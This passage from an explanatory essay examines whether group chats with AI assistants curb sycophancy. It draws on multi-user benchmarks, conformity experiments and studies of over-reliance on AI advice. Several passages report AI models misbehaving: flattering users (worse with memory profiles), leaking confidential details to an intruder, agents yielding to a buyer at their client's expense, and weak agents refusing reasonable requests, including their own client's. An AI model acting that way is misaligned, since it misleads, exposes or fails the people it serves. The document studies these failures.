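| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 98.6 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average of the 26 models and Llama 3 8B the lowest. The better models can usually identify whose request takes priority when the rules specify it, but they are still less accurate when people disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, carried out instructions with 94% accuracy when colleagues' requests were compatible and 87% when they clashed.

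The benchmark is useful here because it shows how well models tell people apart, which they must do before they can treat them fairly. None of the three tests measures flattery, so a model could score 100 on all of them and still flatter every colleague.

Scheduling gives the clearest evidence on that point. Yang and colleagues reran the scheduling tasks with the same calendars and constraints, but with one organiser speaking for everybody. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models they tried. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63% to 94% when all the constraints were known at the start. Since the scheduling problem was the same, most of the difficulty lay in dealing with several people who each spoke for themselves. When they did, success also fell as the group grew from 2 to 20.

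Another rerun comes close to testing whether having other people present helps a model resist pressure. The researchers repeated the conversations about confidential information with only one person in each. GPT-5.2 gave away protected details in 32% of conversations when an intruder was the only person writing to it, and in none when colleagues were also writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, by contrast, fell three times as far over a conversation when others were present.

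GPT-5.2's improvement had a drawback. It served nearly all authorised people when they were alone with it, but only 60% when others were present. The presence of others made it more guarded with everyone, which is not the same as being better at telling a fair request from a manipulative one. Another AI model played all the people, and an intruder seeking a password applies a different kind of pressure from a friend seeking reassurance. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that extra people affect every model the same way.

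Muses-Bench also includes a small test of deference to seniority. The researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title, usually an intern or junior employee, and told the models to ignore titles. Three of the four models managed this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 7 points, which suggests it still gave some weight to the titles. There seems to be no comparable test of deference to a majority with human participants.

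### When the assistant has a client

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, studied agents that are supposed to represent one person while talking to another, as when an AI sells a used car for its owner. The owner might tell the agent to accept no less than $12,000 and to keep that figure secret. If a buyer then says "$11,500, take it or leave it" and the agent agrees, it has given in to the buyer at the owner's expense. Li and Shi trace this behavior to the same training that produces sycophancy, because both involve deferring to whoever is speaking.

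One study tested 13 models on 36 tasks in which an agent acts for a client, each with three sets of instructions, and had another model judge whether the agent had failed its client. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of conversations, three failed in 53.6% or more, and one fell in between.

The three worst models mostly refused reasonable requests, including their own client's, and were not especially eager to please the buyer. Judges recorded that kind of refusal in 67% of these models' conversations and a leaked secret in 3%, compared with 14% and 12% for the nine better models. Most of the models could therefore hold a position against the person they were talking to, provided someone had told them whose side to take. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this type, and the paper promotes a set of loyalty instructions that he and Shi wrote.

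A shared assistant usually has no such instruction. Mia and Jonas are both its users, and neither has asked it to represent them. The buyer and the owner in Li and Shi's tests also talk to the agent in separate channels, so the owner cannot interrupt when the agent starts to give way, as Jonas could in a shared chat. But if Jonas set up the chat and wrote its standing instructions, which ChatGPT's group chats allowed, the assistant might treat his account of the quarrel as background fact and so take his side, though neither flatmate had asked it to.

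### Memory can look like a group effect

What the assistant knows about each person may also differ between group and private chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such knowledge matters. In the study, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. A model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, much as commercial assistants do.

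The researchers asked five models for advice, both with a profile and without any context, on ten conflicts in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Adding a profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30%), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%) and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini (from 73%).

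The students' full conversations affected the same three models much less, with rises of 12, 2 and 4 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the personal details. Llama 4 Scout, however, responded to the conversations but not to the profiles.

ChatGPT's group chats, which OpenAI has since retired, did not use personal memory. If the assistant flattered people less there, the missing memory could have been the reason, and a user could have got the same benefit by turning memory off in a private chat. That explanation looks weaker for this product, though, because the group chats ran on GPT-5.1 at launch, the only model in the study that showed no significant change with either profiles or past conversations. The researchers tested it through the API, so ChatGPT itself may have behaved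 differently.

The effect may also depend on what people ask the assistant to do. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate, and found that the effect of personalisation on their independence varied with their role. Memory might therefore matter less when two flatmates ask the assistant to settle an argument than when one of them wants comfort.

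Even with personal memory switched off, a long conversation can make a model more sycophantic. Jain and colleagues also put long, unrelated conversations containing no information about the user before the advice questions. Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A group thread that has run for months is also a long conversation, and it contains a lot of information about its members.

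## Whether other people help someone resist pressure to agree

Even if an assistant flatters a group as much as it flatters one person, the others in the chat could help each member resist it. Psychologists have studied that kind of help since the 1950s, mostly in experiments where the pressure came from people. They call it conformity when someone changes their stated or actual judgement to match that of others. Their work most relevant to group mode is on the dissenting ally, another person present who openly disagrees with the source of the pressure.

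### One voice against a majority

In the early 1950s Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, gave male students what looked like a test of visual judgement. Each sat in a classroom with six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was obvious. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reports that 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's were wrong only 0.7% of the time.

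Everyone in each group except one student was working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, and the student was seated so as to hear nearly all of them before speaking. On those rounds, the 123 students tested answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never went along with the group, while slightly more than a quarter did so on at least eight of the 12 rounds.

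Friendship made no clear difference to the error rate. At one of the three colleges, the others in the room were often the student's friends or acquaintances, and the error rate was 33.4%, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two. Those differences could be due to chance, and the colleges differed in other ways. Asch noticed, though, that the students facing their friends seemed the most torn.

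Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, describes what happened when he changed the number of opponents or gave the student some company.

| What the others did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| A majority, plus a partner who answered correctly | A quarter as many as without the partner |
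| A majority, plus a dissenter whose answer was wrong but closer to the truth | The majority's effect fell by about a third |
| A majority, plus a dissenter whose answer was even further from the truth | 9% |

In the last row, even a dissenter who was more wrong than everybody else freed most students to say what they saw. So an ally doesn't have to know the right answer. This is good news for group mode, because a friend who doubts an assistant's tax advice may know no more about tax than the person who asked for it.

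But this protection weakened when the partner stopped disagreeing with the majority. In another version, a partner answered correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 students never gave in to the majority. When the partner then began agreeing with the majority, the students' errors rose to about the level of students who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment. A friend who objects to an assistant's advice and then backs down may therefore leave the other person less protected than a friend who objects and then leaves the conversation.

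Students liked their partners but denied that the partners had helped them resist pressure to agree. Those who gave in also underestimated how often they had done so. People's own reports are therefore a poor guide to whether their friends help them think for themselves.

### Wanting to be right and wanting to fit in

A student might follow the majority because they think so many people are unlikely to be wrong, or because disagreeing would be embarrassing. Psychologists call the first informational influence and the second normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard introduced these terms in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), where they tried to separate the two influences by running versions of Asch's experiment with 101 students at New York University.

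They used three opponents and two series of rounds, and the opponents were wrong in 24 rounds. In some versions the students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, and lights on a panel supposedly showed what the others had chosen. In one of these, the researchers told the students that they were a team, and that the five most accurate of 20 teams would win theatre tickets.

| Version | Average errors out of 24 |
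|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, in a team competing for tickets | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after first writing an answer on paper the student kept | 1.67 |
| Face to face, after first writing an answer on signed paper for the experimenter | 2.52 |

Students made fewer errors when they answered anonymously, but many errors remained. This suggests that much of the influence was informational, meaning that students treated the others' answers as evidence of what was correct. The experiment only roughly separates this influence from the pressure to fit in, because many students hadn't understood that the others couldn't identify them.

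The team result is more worrying for shared assistants at work. Students in teams had a reason to trust their own eyes, because there was a prize for accuracy, yet they made twice as many errors as anonymous students who were not in a team. Seven of the 15 students in teams said unprompted that they had felt an obligation to the others, while none of the anonymous students outside a team mentioned one. Colleagues who share a deadline and a channel may feel the same obligation. If two of them have welcomed a wrong figure from Claude, the third could find it harder to object than a stranger would.

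Writing an answer first cut face-to-face errors by about three quarters. Anonymous students who wrote their answers on a toy pad and wiped it clean after each round averaged 3.90 errors, compared with 1.37 for those whose notes stayed on paper. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that a lasting record felt public even when nobody was going to collect it. A group chat member who posts an opinion before the assistant replies leaves the same kind of lasting record.

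An AI's influence is probably more informational than normative, because few people fear that a chatbot will think less of them. Deutsch and Gerard used a measuring instrument as an example. Someone who trusts the instrument may doubt their own eyes when it contradicts them, even though they don't want its approval. According to OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally changes what people privately believe. If so, people can go on believing an assistant's bad advice after the conversation ends, whereas someone who agreed with it only to avoid annoying their colleagues may reconsider afterward.

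### Companions who refuse and companions who comply

Allies seem to help people resist pressure to agree both by making disagreement less lonely and by providing credible information. In *Social Support and Conformity* (1971), Vernon Allen and John Levine gave some participants an ally with very thick glasses and obviously poor eyesight. According to Macmillan's textbook *Discovering Psychology*, even this ally reduced conformity on visual questions, but an ally with normal sight reduced it more. A friend who understands leases should therefore be a better check on an assistant's advice about a lease than one who has never rented a flat.

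Stanley Milgram's *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965) comes closer to a group chat, because the pressure came from an authority who was instructing both the participant and his companions. In the experiments, held at Yale, an experimenter ordered ordinary men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that.

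Of 40 men who took the orders alone, 26 continued to the maximum shock. In a second version, each participant worked beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers. One actor refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210, and the experimenter told the participant to carry on without them. Only 4 of 40 participants continued to the maximum. In a third version, the two actors obeyed without protest, and 29 of 40 participants continued to the maximum.

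In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants joined by two actors who obeyed were about as obedient as participants who were alone. The difference was three men in 40, which could easily be chance. When two actors refused, the share of participants who obeyed fully fell from 65% to 10%. Milgram thought the actors' refusal showed participants that refusing was possible and that nothing terrible followed.

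The safety of group mode depends on this distinction. Three colleagues who read an assistant's plan, add a thumbs-up and move on are like the compliant pair, even if they privately doubt the plan. Silence is little better, because the person who asked can't tell whether it means doubt or satisfaction. How often someone in a chat writes "I don't think that's right" is a much better measure of its safety than how many members it has.

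These experiments are old, and most of the participants were American men. CUNY's *Social Psychology* notes that people may conform less than they did in Asch's time, based partly on Rod Bond and Peter Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996). *Culture and Conformity* combined 133 Asch-style experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s. Conformity was higher in countries whose cultures place more weight on the group. People also conformed more when the question was ambiguous and when the majority were not outsiders. Both conditions are common when friends discuss whether one of them should leave a partner.

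Group pressure still leads people to give wrong answers. FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching resource from a network that promotes reproducible research, cites a replication of Asch's experiment with 210 participants, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader's *The Power of Social Influence* (2023). Under group pressure, the Swiss students gave wrong answers about lines 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure, and 25% of the time when correct answers earned money. On political statements, which have no correct answer, they conformed 38% of the time. The replication had no condition with an ally, so it didn't test whether having one helps people resist.

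### Does an audience dilute the pressure?

There is another way in which company could protect people, and it would work even if nobody objected. In *The Psychology of Social Impact* (1981), Bibb Latané proposed that social pressure resembles light from a lamp. More lamps make a surface brighter, and each lamp adds less than the one before. When one lamp has to light several surfaces, each receives less. In symbols:

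*pressure on one person from N sources = s × Nᵗ*

*pressure on each of N people from one source = s ÷ Nᵗ*

Here *s* is the pressure one source puts on one person, which depends on the source's status and closeness, and *t* is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ana wants to leave her job and open a café, and an assistant's praise makes her 12 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, when she asks alone. If she asks in a chat with Ben and Carla instead, and *t* is 0.5, the praise moves each of the three by 12 ÷ √3, or about 7 points. Ana is better off, but Ben and Carla have also moved, so the total across the three is about 21 points instead of 12.

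The benefit to Ana also disappears if Ben and Carla both write that the café is a wonderful idea. If their opinions carry as much weight as the assistant's, the pressure on her from all three is 12 × √3, or about 21 points. Her friends can cut the pressure almost in half by listening or nearly double it by praising the idea.

Research on how much the pressure on each person falls when a group shares it suggests a smaller *t*. In *Diffusion of Responsibility and Restaurant Tipping* (1975), Freeman, Walker and colleagues found that people dining alone tipped about 19%, while parties of five or six tipped about 13%. That fits a *t* of roughly 0.22, which would reduce Ana's share only from 12 points to 9.4. But tipping is an imperfect test, because larger parties have larger bills, and people may tip a smaller percentage on a large bill regardless of party size.

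In a better-controlled test, reported in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked blindfolded students wearing headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Students who believed one other person was shouting with them produced 82% as much sound as they did alone. The figure was 74% for those who believed five others were shouting. The request lost force as it addressed more people, but slowly, so three listeners would each still feel about three quarters or more of it.

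The other half of the theory fits Asch's results badly. It predicts that the first opponent should have the largest effect and each further one a smaller effect. In Asch's experiments, the second opponent added 10 percentage points to the error rate and the third added 18, both more than the first, while further opponents hardly changed it. The formula also has no term for an ally. If one of eight opponents becomes a partner, the number of sources falls from eight to seven, and with a *t* of 0.5 the pressure should drop by about 6%, but Asch's truthful partner reduced errors by 75%.

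It is unknown whether any of this dilution happens with an AI. It may not happen with flattery, because flattery usually has one target. When the assistant tells Ana that her instincts are excellent, it is complimenting only her, even though Ben and Carla see it.

### When the majority is made of machines

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) summarises several studies that used Asch's method with robots, with mixed results. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity when robots gave the wrong answers. Salomons and colleagues used a different version of the task and found that people did conform to a group of robots. Vollmer and colleagues found that children went along with the robots, while adults tended to resist.

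The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) notes that in earlier studies people followed robots less than humans on simple visual tasks, but more readily when the task was uncertain, such as judging an emotion. Questions that ask for advice nearly always involve uncertainty too.

Tsuchiya and Baba tested advice from several AIs at once. They gave 260 people in Japan 50 cases each and asked them to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want a second meeting. Participants made a prediction, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Each adviser was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

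People did not reliably switch to the AIs' answer more often when they had more advisers. In two of the tasks, they were slightly more accurate with three advisers than with one (73.7% versus 70.6% for incomes, for example), and having five did not improve accuracy further. Whether the advisers agreed mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows what happened in the three-adviser panels when a participant's first answer differed from the answer most of the advisers gave.

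| Task | Gave up a right answer: all three AIs wrong | Gave up a right answer: one AI dissented | Accepted a correction: all three AIs right | Accepted a correction: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

In the first pair of columns, the dissenting AI, like Asch's truthful partner, gave the participant's own correct answer while the other two were wrong. People abandoned that answer about half as often as they did without a dissenter. In the second pair, the majority was right, and a mistaken dissenter made people much less likely to accept the correction. Dissent made people more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, and their accuracy in these disagreements was slightly lower with a dissenter than without one in all three tasks.

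Some of the difference may be due to the cases themselves rather than to dissent. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign dissent at random. The AIs disagreed on some cases and not others, and the disputed cases were probably different in kind. The pattern was also weaker with five advisers. A lone dissenter reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but it did not reliably help people keep a right answer against a wrong majority in any task.

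In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 people from Britain and the United States in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents and varied how many agents disagreed with the participant. They recorded each participant's opinions and confidence over four rounds. In the first version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the second, two agents supported the participant and one objected. The third began like the second, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

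On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. Their opinions moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than when supporting agents switched sides one by one, a medium to large difference. People facing a single opposing agent changed their opinions least. On questions of value, such as which policy to prefer, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

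Unanimous AIs can evidently put pressure on a person, at least on questions of fact. It is harder to tell from this design how much an ally relieves that pressure, because the versions differed in the number of opponents as well as supporters. Only the third round of the last version had one supporter against two opponents, the arrangement closest to Asch's experiments in which the participant had a partner.

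People also guessed at why the agents behaved as they did. Some saw the defections as accumulating evidence, and by the end participants in that version were more confident than those with a single objector. Others suspected that the agents were following each other or a script, and held firmly to their own positions. A friend who changes sides in a real chat would presumably give a reason, which could make the change more persuasive.

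### A companion who gives in

Sasaki and Inaba's own experiment is the closest to a chat in which one assistant addresses two people. GPT-4.1 spent five turns encouraging Japanese participants to eat regular or balanced meals. Some of the 480 participants talked to it alone. The rest had a companion named Yuu, another AI, which raised doubts at first. In two versions, Yuu came to agree with GPT-4.1 in the third turn, and in the other it stayed doubtful to the end.

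Participants rated their eating habits beforehand and their intentions afterwards, on scales from 1 to 5. Those whose companion, Yuu, stayed doubtful shifted 0.36 points less than those who had no companion. The shift was largest when Yuu first made small talk with the participant and later gave in. These participants shifted 0.63 points more than those with whom Yuu made the same small talk but stayed doubtful. When Yuu gave in without having made small talk, the shift was significantly smaller.

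A companion who openly doubted the advice protected people from persuasion, while one who agreed left them roughly where they would have been alone. The paper's title suggests that a persuaded companion pulls the human along, but the evidence for this is less clear. People were more persuaded with a persuaded Yuu than with a doubtful one, and their own ratings of how far they had accepted the advice jumped in the turn in which Yuu gave in. However, neither version of the persuaded Yuu made a significant difference compared with no companion. Milgram found the same pattern 60 years earlier with refusing and obedient peers.

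Here the protection was unwelcome because the advice to eat breakfast was sound. Yuu's doubts would have discouraged people from following this advice as effectively as they might with bad advice. The measure is also weak because it compares what people said they did with what they said they would like to do, and nobody checked what they ate.

### The friend who objects to praise

All three experiments used AI companions in place of friends, so none put two people in the same conversation with an AI. A friend's effect could be stronger or weaker than Yuu's. Ana may trust Ben more than any chatbot because she has known him for years, but he may be less willing to disagree with her because he has to see her on Friday.

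Flattery also differs from the pressure in Asch's experiments because it agrees with what a person already thinks. Asch's students were under pressure to give up something they could see was true, and the partner backed their own judgement. Ana already likes the idea of a café and the assistant agrees with her, so Ben's objection contradicts them both. To her, he is a lone opponent rather than an ally, and in Asch's experiments a lone opponent hardly moved anyone.

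Ben's chances are better than that 3.6% suggests, because a café's prospects are much less certain than the length of a line, and people are easier to influence when they are uncertain. But Lee and Lee's version with two supporters and one objector, the same arrangement as Ana's chat, produced the smallest and slowest changes of opinion. Some of their participants dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the objector more seriously, especially when the objector gave reasons they could check. So Ben would do better to cite the rent and the number of customers needed to cover it than to say he has a bad feeling.

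Ana will find it easier to listen to Ben if she already had doubts that the assistant's praise had suppressed. In that case, Ben is an ally, and his message makes her feel free to say what she half believed.

Ben is the one under the kind of pressure that Asch studied. He thinks the plan is reckless, but he has just read messages from his friend and a fluent AI agreeing that it is brilliant. He may well decide to say nothing. In Asch's experiment, two opponents were enough to make students answer wrongly 13.6% of the time, even though the correct answer was obvious and no friendship was at stake.

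Ben's response could depend on Carla. If she has already posted a doubt, even a poorly informed one, the chat is no longer unanimous and Ben has a partner, as Asch's students did. If she is as keen on the café as Ana, the friends may talk each other into greater certainty, which psychologists call group polarisation. An assistant assigned to argue the other side could raise the first doubt when nobody else wants to.

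## Whether groups follow wrong AI advice less often than individuals

Research on conformity doesn't settle whether Ben and Carla would make Ana more or less likely to act on bad advice, because that depends on what they write. The most direct test of what groups do is an early one from 2023, in which Chiang and colleagues gave the same AI's advice to people working alone and to people who had to decide together. The AI was COMPAS, a commercial program that many American states have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It makes predictions but cannot hold a conversation.

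### Six defendants and an algorithm

Chiang and colleagues preregistered the experiment and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Florida, including their age, race, current charge and number of earlier crimes. They also saw COMPAS's prediction of whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, then made their own.

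Participants first practised on eight defendants and learned the outcome after each one. COMPAS was right about five of the eight, so everyone had seen it make mistakes. Then 93 people judged six more defendants alone, and 233 did so in 92 groups of two or three. Group members discussed each case in a text chat, using animal avatars instead of names, and could move on only when they all chose the same answer. Each correct answer earned every member 40 cents.

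| | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed wrong AI advice more often than individuals did, the opposite of what the safety claim predicts. They also followed correct advice more often. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

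Discussion did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones. Individuals followed correct predictions ten percentage points more often than wrong ones, and groups eight points more often. Groups differed mainly in agreeing with COMPAS more often, in 73% of all cases compared with 60% for individuals. In a pilot, people who judged the same defendants without seeing COMPAS's predictions matched those predictions only 42% of the time, so coincidence explains only part of the agreement.

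People working alone correctly judged 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white ones, while groups correctly judged 57% and 59%. Discussion may therefore have narrowed the gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants, even though it did not reduce over-reliance on the AI.

### The AI as a tiebreaker

Judging by the chat logs, groups may have followed COMPAS so often because its prediction was the first message in every chat and some groups used it to settle disagreements. Many groups began by discussing the prediction, and some members posted it again later to remind the others. In one group, a participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Another member, who had leaned towards a different answer, then gave in.

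The rules probably encouraged this. A group couldn't continue until it was unanimous, and siding with the algorithm let the group finish without anyone having to win the argument. Friends face the same pressure to agree when they choose a restaurant, but not when they discuss whether Ana should leave her job, because that decision is hers.

In another group, one member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others immediately dropped COMPAS's prediction. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow an AI when all members have weak, conflicting opinions, and overrule it when one member is sure it is wrong. They did not test this, but it fits Asch's finding that a single dissenter can make others more willing to disagree.

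Groups that correctly overruled COMPAS were also more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale), though the difference was barely statistically significant. This suggests that working in a group can make people more confident when they rightly reject an AI's advice, even if they reject it less often.

Groups relied on COMPAS less when their members judged defendants differently. Before the main experiment, Chiang and colleagues measured how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each participant's unaided predictions. In 13 groups, no two members were influenced in the same way. These groups followed COMPAS in 60% of cases, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups followed it in 75%. The 13 groups were no more accurate, however, and are too few to support firm conclusions. Inviting people who think differently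 may make a group more sceptical of an AI without making it better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

### When more reliance means fewer errors

Whether groups' greater reliance helps or harms them depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of cases in which it is right, the rates in the experiment give:

*errors alone = 0.37 × p + 0.53 × (1 − p)*

*errors in a group = 0.24 × p + 0.68 × (1 − p)*

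Groups make 13 percentage points fewer errors than individuals when the AI is right and 15 points more when it is wrong. Groups therefore make fewer errors overall only if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time, the value of *p* at which 0.13 × *p* equals 0.15 × (1 − *p*). COMPAS was right for 56.7% of the defendants that Chiang and colleagues used, just above that threshold, so it makes sense that groups and individuals barely differed in accuracy.

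The 54% is approximate because there were so few participants, and the true break-even could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 80%, assuming the two differences are independent. People would probably also change how often they followed an AI if they saw it fail much more or less often than COMPAS did.

Even so, the calculation shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to an AI that tends to agree with users when they are wrong. Suppose Ana asks an assistant 100 questions. She has the right idea on 70 of them, and the assistant answers 90% of those correctly. She is mistaken on the other 30, and the assistant answers only 40% of those correctly because it tends to agree with her. Applying the rates from the COMPAS experiment to these invented figures gives the following errors.

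| Questions | AI is right | Errors if Ana decides alone | Errors if the group decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 on which Ana is right | 90% | 27 | 20 |
| 30 on which Ana is mistaken | 40% | 14 | 15 |
| All 100 | 75% | 41 | 35 |

On the 30 questions where Ana needed someone to correct her, the group did slightly worse than she would have done alone. A company that counted only total errors would miss this and conclude that the group had helped. Real assistants may also fall below the break-even point on questions where the user needs correcting. Cheng and colleagues tested models on posts by people whom Reddit readers had blamed. Of the replies that took a position, only 49% sided with the readers.

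The calculation may still overestimate how well groups avoid wrong advice, because COMPAS's mistakes had nothing to do with what anyone in the chat wanted. But if Ana's friends are divided about the café and let a flattering assistant break the tie, it will tend to side with her.

### A second opinion without a discussion

Two members of Chiang's team later found the opposite pattern when people saw another person's answer but didn't talk to that person. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to classify 20 film reviews as positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was wrong for five of the reviews. Some also saw the answer of another worker, who had classified the same review earlier without seeing the AI's answer.

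When these second opinions came from workers who agreed with the AI about three quarters of the time, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Both effects were larger when the workers disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy did not change significantly.

On those figures, a second opinion prevents more errors than it causes only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time. In the COMPAS experiment, group discussion had the reverse effect and helped when the AI was usually right. When an assistant often wrongly sides with the user, an independent second opinion therefore looks more useful than a group that has to agree.

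When the second opinion contradicted the AI, people in the film-review experiment followed the AI less, whether its answer was correct or not, so they do not seem to have worked out who was right. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may use disagreement as a shortcut for judging how reliable the AI is.

In another experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues presented the same second opinions as coming from either a worker or a second AI, and found no clear difference in reliance. Another chatbot might therefore work as well as a friend in a task like this. But the second opinions actually came from people, and two chatbots may make the same mistakes more often than a chatbot and a person do.

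In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could request second opinions, but most never did. The 31 people who requested at least one from workers who usually agreed with the AI followed its wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who didn't have the option. They were not significantly more likely to reject its correct answers. Lu and colleagues did not find this combination of results when the second opinions came from workers who usually disagreed with the AI.

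That result comes from a small exploratory comparison, and people who ask for help may differ from those who don't in ways the researchers did not measure. It is still encouraging for someone who checks an assistant's advice with a friend. The friend might help most when the person already suspects something is wrong, but someone enjoying flattery may never think to ask.

### Deciding before the AI answers

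The two sets of experiments differed in both their tasks and the order of events. The workers who gave second opinions formed them without seeing the AI's answer, and nobody had to agree with them. Members of the COMPAS groups saw the algorithm's prediction before they discussed anything.

Research on other kinds of advice also suggests that order matters. In experiments by Schultze and co-authors (2019), 303 pairs and 194 individuals made a judgement and then received an outside opinion. The pairs gave that opinion less weight than the individuals did. Earlier research had found the same and attributed it to pairs' greater confidence in their first judgement.

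In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six groups of four. A simulated chatbot gave advice that the researchers had written beforehand, with 13 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The first nine answers were all correct, to build trust.

Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. Some groups then agreed on an answer before seeing the chatbot's advice, while others saw the advice first and then talked. The individuals considered the advice and answered again.

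In the groups that talked before seeing the chatbot's advice, members first answered privately. When the researchers combined these answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the result was right on 50% of puzzles. Discussion raised accuracy to 58%, and the chatbot's advice then raised it to 75%. Groups that saw the advice first ended up right on 79% of puzzles, and individuals on 69%. The chatbot alone was right on 68%.

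Groups were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. The groups that talked first resisted wrong advice the most, but they also rejected more of the chatbot's correct answers. Settling on an answer together may have made them reluctant to change it, whether or not it was right.

The experiment is far too small to show which order is best. The paper reports six groups, although its statistics imply seven. The groups that talked first also had only one minute to consider the chatbot's advice, while everyone else had two. Even so, the results contradict any simple rule that groups over-rely on AI. Participants may have avoided over-relying on the chatbot because they had committed to an answer before seeing its advice, as Deutsch and Gerard's students had when they resisted their peers.

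In a similar design with a more complicated task, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, had 256 people work in pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes with help from an imperfect AI. The pairs made better decisions after the AI's advice than before it. They seem to have combined the advice with their own reasoning, and the improvement did not come from agreeing with the AI more. Nobody did the task alone, so the study does not show whether having a partner mattered.

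### Quiz teams with two AIs

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) also had teams answer first. It followed nine teams made up of 23 experienced quiz players. On the questions relevant here, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AIs, and then gave its final answer. The AIs used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. An AI picked at random was right 59% of the time. Teams abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have. When they were wrong and an AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer 3.9% of the time.

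These rates are far below the 68% in the COMPAS experiment, but they measure something narrower. Chiang and colleagues counted every wrong prediction that a group followed, while Gor and colleagues counted a team as over-relying only if its initial answer was right. In half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in its answer. It then took an AI's answer 96% of the time, even though the AI was wrong in about a quarter of those cases.

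The teams also had practice and feedback that most group chats lack, since they saw how each AI performed as the tournament went on. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27% of the time at first and 75% of the time by the end. No one played alone, so the study cannot show whether individuals would have learned just as fast.

When a three-person team's first answer was wrong and one AI happened to give the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were particularly prone to this. The situation resembles flattery, but these AIs agreed with the team by accident, and a sycophantic assistant would do so far more often.

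### Chatbots at work

Nobody appears to have repeated the COMPAS comparison with a modern chatbot and measured how often groups and individuals follow its wrong answers. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the closest study in design, randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it.

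According to The Decoder's *AI users can match two person team performance study suggests*, pairs with AI produced the best work, though on average it was not significantly better than that of individuals with AI. These pairs were also the most likely to produce an idea in the top tenth. That is a reason to use AI with a colleague, but the study did not count how many bad AI suggestions people accepted, and a pair that accepted some could still produce a good idea.

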